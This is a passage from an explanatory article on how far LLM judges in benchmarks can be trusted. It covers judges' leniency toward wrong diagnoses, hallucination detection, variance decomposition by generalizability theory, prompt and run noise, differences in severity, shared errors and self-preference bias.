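| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
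| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

Even the judge that was strictest overall approved almost half of the failures. In one case, the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned signs of it, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further down. The experts scored the diagnosis 0, while automated judges that had been given the correct diagnosis scored it 1.

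GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of what Ajmal M. and colleagues call incorrect reasoning chains. DeepSeek's distilled model approved only 33.3% of those reasoning chains, but it approved every failure of communication. Llama approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

The 97.0% figure shows that GPT-4o-mini was far more lenient than the experts about the breadth and depth of the alternative diagnoses a model considered. On this criterion, an answer gets 0 if it states a single diagnosis without justification and 1 if it systematically compares three to five. A model could therefore fail by considering too few alternatives even if each step it took was valid, so the figure does not show that the judge failed to notice invalid logic. The judge also had the correct diagnosis to compare against but no reference answer for the reasoning, which may contribute to the gap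 between the two criteria.

The study doesn't report how many failures there were for each criterion, so the 97.0% may rest on a few dozen cases. It also reports approval rates only for failures. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored a perfect 0%, so these figures can't show how well a judge separates good reasoning from bad.

The experts' ratings show why an overall score may fall too little when the facts get worse. In the versions with the fewest clues, the average rating for diagnostic accuracy fell to 0.453, but GPT-4o-mini's communication rating was still 0.881. If a judge combines accuracy and communication into one score, clear writing will partly offset wrong diagnoses.

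### Errors that models make on their own

Planted errors have a known location, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make in normal use. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators instead labeled hallucinations in summaries by ten models. On the final set of 660 summaries, the best automatic detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%, and GPT-4o reached 56%.

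These figures come from unusually difficult cases. The researchers chose source texts whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among five automatic detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo acting as judges. The selection therefore favoured summaries that GPT judges were likely to get wrong. On the three other datasets that Tamber and colleagues used, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was between 76% and 85% when it read whole summaries.

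People also found the FaithBench summaries hard to label. Annotators could call an addition to the source "benign" if general knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if readers might disagree about it. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.748 when only the clear labels counted and 0.58 with "questionable" as a separate category. In some groups, agreement was as low as 0 before the annotators discussed their labels. A judge that disagrees with the final label may therefore be making the same choice that a careful annotator made at first.

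Human-annotated examples can help a judge with such cases. Tamber and his co-authors tested judges on FaithBench, excluding the benign and questionable summaries. The best judge without examples, o3-mini (high), had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. They then gave it the nine other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels and notes, a method they call FaithJudge. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, and Youden's J rose from about 0.38 to 0.68. With the examples, it passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries and flagged 322 of the 396 hallucinated ones.

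The judge still reported too few hallucinations. It flagged 349 of those 599 summaries, including false alarms, while the annotators had flagged 396. It was also inconsistent about true additions that the source did not support, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries. As with "Rembrandt, in 1642", the verdict depends on whether the judge is checking that a claim is true or that the source supports it.

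FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more accurately than Vectara's older leaderboard, which relies on a small trained detector. When all three kinds of hallucination count, FaithJudge put six of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order to the human labels, compared with 16 for the older leaderboard. FaithJudge only works where people have already labelled other answers based on the same source. A benchmark with fixed questions could collect these labels once and reuse them for new models, but a judge scoring answers to unseen questions would not have them.

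### Newer judges

LLM judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has improved quickly since 2024. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in separate attempts at the same question, so a judge could not simply prefer one model's style. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and got no credit if its choice changed. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing.

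The researchers avoided ordinary preference votes because people often favour an answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. Chen and colleagues later found that a simple predictor using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons. A judge could therefore agree with most of those votes without checking any facts.

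Two years later, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 17 collections of paired answers, including JudgeBench. Without any special adaptation, Kimi-K3 chose the correct answer in 93.5% of the JudgeBench pairs, Qwen 3.6-27B in 90.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 71.4%. These figures come from a held-out quarter of the data, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 results. If the test used about 88 pairs, a quarter of the original 350, the margin of error would be about 5 points for Kimi-K3 and 9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi-K3's 93.5% is still far above chance, but the gap between the models shows that a recent model is not necessarily a good judge.

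JudgeBench is easier for a judge than most benchmarks in two ways. A strong model can often work out the answer to a question itself and then pick the response that agrees. The judge also chooses between two responses, while a benchmark judge usually sees one and has to decide how many points to deduct for an error. Because the labels depend on the final answer, a judge can do well on JudgeBench without detecting a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

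Judges also still disagree about facts. Cao and colleagues also asked their judges to compare answers on 87 qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, where 50% would be chance. The low agreement on accuracy partly reflects the choice of cases, since judges that disagree about accuracy are more likely to prefer different answers overall.

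The 2026 results for single answers also show less progress than the JudgeBench figures. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers even with the better of two prompts. In the overclaiming tests, the best judge missed more than two in five changes of meaning. Strong recent judges are much better than GPT-4o was at choosing between a right and a wrong answer, but an unchanged score is still weak evidence that an answer's facts and reasoning are unchanged.

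## How much scores vary with the run, the judge and the questions

A model's average score depends on the quality of its answers, but also on which questions the benchmark's makers chose, which judge they used, how they worded the judge's prompt and which run they recorded. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, estimates how much each of these contributes. Researchers ask several judges to grade every model's answers to the same questions more than once, then divide the variance of the scores among these sources.

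### Splitting the variation into parts

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the theory to benchmarks with LLM judges. When the same judge scores every model on the same questions, a hard question or a harsh judge lowers every model's score, so these effects cancel out when the models are compared. The remaining variation in scores comes from lasting differences between models and four kinds of error. The values below are invented for the eight-model benchmark.

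| Part | Source of variation | Value | Shrinks with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²ₛ | Lasting differences between models | 0.70 | (not an error) |
| σ²ₛᵢ | Some questions suit some models better | 4.4 | Questions |
| σ²ₛⱼ | Some judges favour some models more than other judges do | 0.20 | Judges only |
| σ²ₛᵢⱼ | A judge reacts in its own way to one model's answer to one question | 3.8 | Questions or judges |
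| σ²ₑ | Chance differences between runs | 1.0 | Questions, judges or runs |

The letters stand for the system under test (s), the item or question (i) and the judge (j). For an average over nᵢ questions, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs:

error = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

reliability = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + error)

With 200 questions, one judge and one run, the error is 0.022 + 0.20 + 0.019 + 0.005 = 0.246. The total variance of the eight averages in the original table is 0.946, so the reliability is 0.70/0.946 ≈ 0.74. About a quarter of the variation between the models' averages is error, mostly from the choice of judge. More questions wouldn't reduce the judge's part of the error, so even with unlimited questions the reliability would only reach 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78.

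Anand also calculates the smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can detect with 95% confidence, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error). The next table applies both formulas to five ways of running the invented benchmark.

| Design | Gradings | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 judge, 1 run | 1,600 | 0.74 | 1.37 |
| 200 questions, 1 judge, 3 runs | 4,800 | 0.74 | 1.37 |
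| 2,000 questions, 1 judge, 1 run | 16,000 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 50 questions, 4 judges, 1 run | 1,600 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| 200 questions, 3 judges, 1 run | 4,800 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The original design can distinguish model A (8.4) from model E (7.0), but not from B, C or D. Splitting the same 1,600 gradings among four judges would help more than using ten times as many questions, provided the extra judges don't make the same errors as the first.

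Many benchmarks estimate their margin of error by resampling only the questions, which leaves out variation from the judge. Here, that method would give a detectable difference of about 0.59 instead of 1.37. On real question sets, Anand found that it understated the detectable difference by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

The wording of the judge's prompt can add the same kind of error. If a benchmark uses only one wording, any advantage that wording gives a particular model stays in the average no matter how many questions there are.

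Under the theory, any difference that judges agree on counts as lasting, even if it comes from a shared preference for long answers, so high reliability does not prove validity.

### Repeated runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so a judge can grade the same answer differently on a second run. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. The judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source in one task and chose the better of two conversations in another. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's α) on both tasks and its balanced accuracy on the summaries.

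| Judge | α, summaries | α, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three | Random choice off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random word choice hurts performance, but the evidence for this is weak because the losses were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

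This noise matters much more for a single answer than for a benchmark average, because chance errors on different answers tend to cancel. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested this on its own benchmark, which compares 39 models on German public-sector tasks. The judge, GPT-4o mini, graded the same 200 answers ten times for each of several measures. The 95% confidence intervals for the average score were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores still varied a little with random word choice turned off.

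A judge can also look more consistent than it is. Anand at first found almost no variation between runs because the service that passed requests to the judges returned stored replies for 99.8% of the repeated requests.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

Repeating the same prompt doesn't test whether rewording it would change the scores. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges the original prompt and three trivial variations of it, which introduced typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

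They analysed the scores with a graded response model, a form of item response theory, which educators use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam. The model assumes that each answer has a hidden quality θ, which stays the same under every wording. The chance that the answer scores at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Each wording has its own thresholds βₖ, which show how good an answer must be to reach each score, and its own α, which shows how sharply the judge separates answers near a threshold. (This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's.)

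The researchers then applied two tests. The first requires the spread in quality among answers with the same score to change little from one wording to another (a coefficient of variation below 0.1). The second requires more than 70% of the variance in estimated quality to come from real differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

When the judges rated whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, two tests checked how stable their scores were across wordings and how much of the variance in their estimates was real. Only GPT-4o and one of two Llama 4 models passed both. GPT-4o mini did badly on the stability test, with a coefficient of 0.92 compared with 0.05 for GPT-4o (lower is more stable). Gemini 2.5 was stable (0.07), but only 55% of the variance in its estimates was real.

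The first test can miss an important effect of wording, which is a uniform shift in scores. If a paraphrase made the judge lower every score by a point, answers with the same score would still vary in quality about as much as before, so the coefficient would hardly change.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Severity is a judge's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than other judges. The most detailed measurement is in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), where LLM judges marked student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and rules before collecting the scores. However, the dated record was in the author's own files, and a copy was added to a public archive only afterwards.

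The essays came from two public collections. One contained 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which markers grade on five criteria for a total of 0 to 1,000 points. The other contained 1,400 English essays in four sets, each with scores from two trained human raters. Twelve judges from four providers scored each Portuguese essay at least three times. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through, so only eleven scored the English essays. The whole study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

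The table shows half of the judges. Severity is the average difference from the human score on the Portuguese essays, and the typical error is the root-mean-square difference after averaging three runs.

| Judge | Severity, points | Correlation with human scores | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
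| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so it can't reveal this difference. The correlations may also understate how well the judges ranked the essays, because the Portuguese human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be noisy. On the English essays, the best judges' scores correlated with one trained rater's scores at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

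Trained human raters differed much less in severity than the LLM judges did. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale on each English set, while the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters' when measured by standard deviation.

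Sunkavalli also split the variance of the Portuguese scores into parts, with essays in the place of models:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays | 56.7% |
| Judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' differing views of particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Essay topics | 3.5% |
| Judges' differing views of particular topics | 1.0% |

Repeating the scoring reduces only the 7.8% that comes from differences between runs. Every judge needed only one or two runs to reach a reliability of 0.80 with itself, but more runs brought the scores little closer to the human ones. If Sonnet 4.6's run-to-run variance matches the panel's average, three runs instead of one would cut its typical error only from about 246 points to 243. Removing its offset of 189 points would help much more, but would still leave a typical error of about 153.

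Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the judges' order from lenient to severe stayed much the same in Portuguese (Kendall's τ = 0.89) but changed considerably in English (τ = 0.56). The study also tested for the halo effect and found no clear evidence that the judges were more prone to it than trained people.

These judges graded essay quality and did not have to find false statements, so the figure of 219 points is weak evidence of how much judges would differ on an answer's accuracy. Dalerci and her co-authors tested this more directly by having three judges grade the same 200 answers for faithfulness to a source. The average score was 0.823 from GPT-4o mini and 0.898 from Mistral Large 3.

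An offset explains only part of the disagreement in that test. The judges' faithfulness scores had a Krippendorff's α of 0.51 and an average rank correlation of 0.55, so they often disagreed about which answers were better. Across all the measures, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the answers because it accepted a causal link only if the source stated it explicitly, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. Repeated runs would not remove this disagreement, because the two judges were applying different definitions of fidelity.

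### When the judge changes

A new version of a judge can score more harshly or more leniently than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same Portuguese essays.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
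| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, but they followed no pattern. One Sonnet update made the judge more lenient, and the next made it harsher. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises offsets, changed clearly in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement with people would stay the same while severity moved. The judges all ran on one company's platform, so some of the change may come from how the platform ran the models rather than from the models themselves.

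Whether such a shift matters depends on how people use the scores. A shift of 133 points out of 1,000 would be 1.33 points on the invented benchmark's 0–10 scale. If a new judge version graded all eight models again and lowered each average by 1.33, their order would not change. But if the benchmark's makers kept the old scores and used the new version only for a ninth model, exactly as good as A, that model would score 7.07 and rank fifth, behind D.

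These differences also affect which scores pass a threshold. If a company required an average of at least 7.0, five of the eight models would pass under the old version and only A under the new one. In the essay study, Nova Lite scored so severely that 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed a 600-point mark on the human score but failed on the judge's. The hallucination rate that Chaduvula and colleagues reported could be affected in the same way, because it is the share of answers scoring below 5.

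Subtracting a fixed number of points may not solve this, because a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, every judge was harsher on good essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters. On another set, the pattern reversed.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four collections of human-labelled judgements. Moving from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. Of the 18 steps from one model to the next, only this one and the same step on another collection remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No MiniMax release was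 reliably better than the one before, though small improvements could have gone undetected. The best judge also differed between collections, so a benchmark's makers can't assume that a judge that does well on other questions will do well on theirs.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Anand measured these errors on real questions by having nine judges score answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Three of the four question sets came from widely used benchmarks. Anand built the fourth from questions that had separated models well in a trial, and tested it on a slightly different group of systems.

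In the table, the smallest detectable difference assumes one judge, one run and the number of questions normally used. The last two columns show the highest reliability one judge could reach with unlimited questions, calculated first from all nine judges and then from six current ones.

| Questions from | Number in normal use | Smallest detectable difference | Highest reliability, nine judges | Highest reliability, six judges |
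|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Anand's own set | 30 | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anand's set has the largest detectable difference, but its reliability is among the higher ones because the systems' average scores were also much further apart (a range of 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench).

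Anand converted 60 improvements from published papers to the same scale. The median was 0.28 points, and all 17 improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than that benchmark's detectable difference. The improvements may still be real. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, which raises the error. The formula also treats the two systems as unrelated, but many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that favors one version's style will probably favor the other's too, so much of the judge's error would cancel.

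The grading method can matter more than the number of judges. With MT-Bench's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers, three judges were enough for a reliability of 0.80 on 30 questions, while Anand's general prompt needed 18 judges. Asking which of two answers was better raised the highest single-judge reliability to 0.986, though the test covered only 11 systems. With this method, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

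More questions and more judges also do not guarantee better agreement with people. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, Anand went from 10 articles to 50 and from one judge to nine. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges identified the experts' three favourite systems 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

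### Comparing models that are close together

Reliability depends on the models as well as the judge. Suppose eight new models took the invented benchmark and differed much less, so that σ²ₛ was 0.07 instead of 0.70. With the same questions, judge and error, reliability would fall from 0.74 to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.246) ≈ 0.22, an effect called range restriction.

A low reliability coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is inaccurate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and was wrong on 4.72% of the items. Its KR-20 was 0.522, which looks poor, but a perfect judge would have scored 0.523. The two values are this close partly by luck, because the judge's errors clustered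 in a way that raised the coefficient. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality.

Zhu raises the same objection to Choi and colleagues' 70% requirement. They say that a judge below 70% "lacks fundamental capability", but a good judge could also fall below it if the answers were all of similar quality. Gemini 2.5's 55% on factual consistency may therefore be partly due to the summaries being similar in quality.

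Conversely, very different answers can make judges look more useful than they are. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Three judges then rated how well each answer reflected the replies people had posted. The researchers call this faithfulness, although a popular reply may not be true. As a control, the judges also rated answers taken from other questions.

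The judges agreed strongly, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.85. But this figure combines real answers, which averaged 2.85 to 3.20 out of 5, with mismatched ones, which averaged 1.11 to 1.18. Much of the agreement may come from how easy it is to spot an answer to the wrong question. Krishnappa and colleagues prefer the combined figure because α falls when scores cover a narrow range. But a benchmark compares only real answers, and the judges scored the models almost the same on those. The largest gap between any two models was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the judge. The researchers had no independent ranking to check against, so the models may really have been about equally good.

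Leading models are often this close. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between them accounted for 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, down from 4.5% for all the systems. Only Arena-Hard still separated them well, where their differences accounted for 15.7%. One judge would put neighbouring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and three judges would do little better.

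In MÖVE's question-answering task, 15 of the other 38 models had confidence intervals that overlapped with the leader's. Some of those models may still be distinguishable from the leader, because two intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison would show a difference. However, Dalerci and her co-authors calculated the intervals by resampling questions, so they do not include the uncertainty from using a single judge. The researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers rather than an exact order.

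## Judge errors that depend on which model is graded

A small error by the judge can change the order of models with similar scores, but only if it affects some models more than others. An error that consistently favours one model doesn't average out over many questions as random errors do, so a longer benchmark makes the measured difference between models more precise without correcting it.

### How a judge can reverse the order of two models

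Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B answers 75%. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers from either model. It fails 90% of A's wrong answers but only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible. The share of answers that the judge passes is the model's judged accuracy:

judged accuracy = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

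A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

B: 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

If model A is really 5 points better than model B, but the judge scores B 6 points higher on average, B would come out ahead in about 92% of tests with 200 questions, assuming chance affects the two models independently. With 2,000 questions, the judge would almost certainly rank them in the wrong order.

This couldn't happen if the judge had the same error rates for both models. Judged accuracy would then rise with true accuracy at a rate equal to Youden's J. With sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 for both models, J is 0.60, so the 5-point gap would shrink to 3 points and A would stay ahead.

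In this example, B overtakes A whenever the judge's specificity for B falls below 74%, so the judge's specificities for A and B can be closer than 90% and 50% and still produce the wrong order. Pooling the two models' answers would hide the problem, because the judge's combined sensitivity of 90% and combined specificity of 68% don't show that the order is wrong.

The direction of the error also matters. If the judge were lenient towards A's wrong answers instead of B's, A would lead by 12 points, which exaggerates the gap but keeps the order. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared rules for choosing answers by a model's confidence and counted how often the judge's systematic error helped the rule that human labels showed to be worse. With a five-point score, this happened in 29 of 48 comparisons for DeepSeek and 21 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When the judge only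 picked a category of error and a fixed table turned it into a score, it happened in 4 of 48 for each. Such an error doesn't always reverse the result, and on the pooled answers every judge still chose the same rule as the human labels.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge may be more lenient with some models because it makes the same mistakes as they do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard (12,032 questions) and 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard (14,042 questions). When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

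Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that almost any model would tend to pick. Whatever the cause, a mistake that the judge shares will look correct to it.

Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did accurate models in general. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 points higher when two models came from the same company, and 5 to 6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. A strong judge from a different company may therefore still share the graded model's mistakes.

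The researchers then simulated a judge by using one model's own answers as the answer key and marking every other model against them. A graded model gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

inflation = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the graded model gets right

The table applies this to an invented judge that is right 80% of the time.

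| Graded model | True accuracy | Same wrong answer as the judge | Right where the judge is wrong | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 60% | 9% | 5% | 64% |
| Weaker, related | 60% | 13.5% | 5% | 68.5% |
| Stronger, unrelated | 90% | 4.2% | 13% | 81.2% |

The two weaker models are equally accurate, but the one related to the judge appears 4.5 points better. The stronger model's lead over the weaker model unrelated to the judge shrinks from 30 points to about 17. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with real answers on HELM. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially models related to it, and underrated more accurate ones.

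The simulated judge never read an answer. A real judge sees the other model's explanation, which may reveal an error or persuade the judge that its own answer was wrong. Two models are also more likely to make the same mistake on a multiple-choice question with only three wrong options than when they write freely. The effect should have the same direction for real judges that have no reference answer, but its size may differ.

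### What a reference answer changes

A correct reference answer should remove much of this effect, because the judge then only has to compare two answers. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single correct answer, but not on news summaries.

A judge may still grade by its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct references in four question sets with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions with a randomly swapped reference, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Across the study, the drop was particularly severe for answers that matched the new reference, which judges wrongly rejected. Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%,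 and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%.

The study also covers the opposite problem, found in most benchmarks, where the reference is right and the judge is wrong. On questions from Natural Questions that a judge had answered wrongly, the judge graded answers about as accurately against the real reference as against its own wrong answer. This suggests that a correct reference usually overcomes a mistake that the judge shares with the model.

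References can also introduce errors. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, yes-or-no grading against references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. In the same study, human annotators considered 26 answers correct that the dataset's labels marked wrong. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. An incomplete reference may therefore replace a judge's bias towards models that share its mistakes with a bias towards models whose correct answers happen to be listed.

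### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that this tendency grew stronger as a model became better at recognising its own text. But a judge might also prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge misses the errors in it.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested the first of these explanations on questions whose answers can be checked. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of the time those answers were better. Judges favored their own worse answers mainly on questions they did badly on.

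Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested the second explanation with a control. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge chose the third model's answer just as often, having written the answer made no difference to its choice.

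On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a 65.4% probability to its own wrong answers, 23.3 points more than to the control answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was 35.5% and the difference was 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This excess was uneven, and on MMLU it was statistically significant for seven of eleven judges.

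The other 90% can still distort a benchmark. Suppose a judge passes 50% of the wrong answers to questions it can't answer itself, and 10% of the wrong answers to questions it can. All its own wrong answers are to questions it can't answer, so it passes 50% of them. If another model makes half its mistakes on questions the judge can answer, the judge passes only 30% of that model's wrong answers. The control removes this advantage because it compares answers to the same question, but a benchmark average includes it.

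An accurate judge can still favor its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs to check. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had.

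The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' programs. Grouping the programs by how hard they were for all twelve judges lowered the ratio to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to 0 in the easiest group. This grouping may not fully separate self-preference from shared mistakes. If GPT-5 misread a problem that most judges understood, it could write a faulty program and then approve it because of the same misreading. On another benchmark, which uses simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve judges showed statistically significant self-preference.

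Self-preference can change a final score by several points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the majority of five other judges did, after adjusting for how strictly it grades in general. For Gemma 3 4B, the bonus was almost 11 points. Llama 4 Maverick showed no bonus, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the small Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low for their quality. Benchmark makers therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting one fixed amount.

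A judge may also favour other models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers by other models from the same families. They compared the support that each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the others. Measuring only how much more a judge supports its own family than the rest is misleading, because the result also reflects the quality of the answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge did not favour Yi at all, but Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

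| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better when the judge came from the same family, and Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points. Using human preferences to control for answer quality hardly changed the estimated effect. Familiarity is one likely cause. Each word of a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge, and this difference statistically accounted for 61% of the effect. The judges were older open-weight models that chose a different winner in 55% of cases when the answers were swapped, so current judges may differ. They also judged overall preference, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would treat false statements.

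### Whether several judges solve the problem

A benchmark could use judges from several model families, so that no model's score depends only on judges from its own family. This seems to help with self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced it but did not remove it. A panel helps much less with mistakes that all the judges make.

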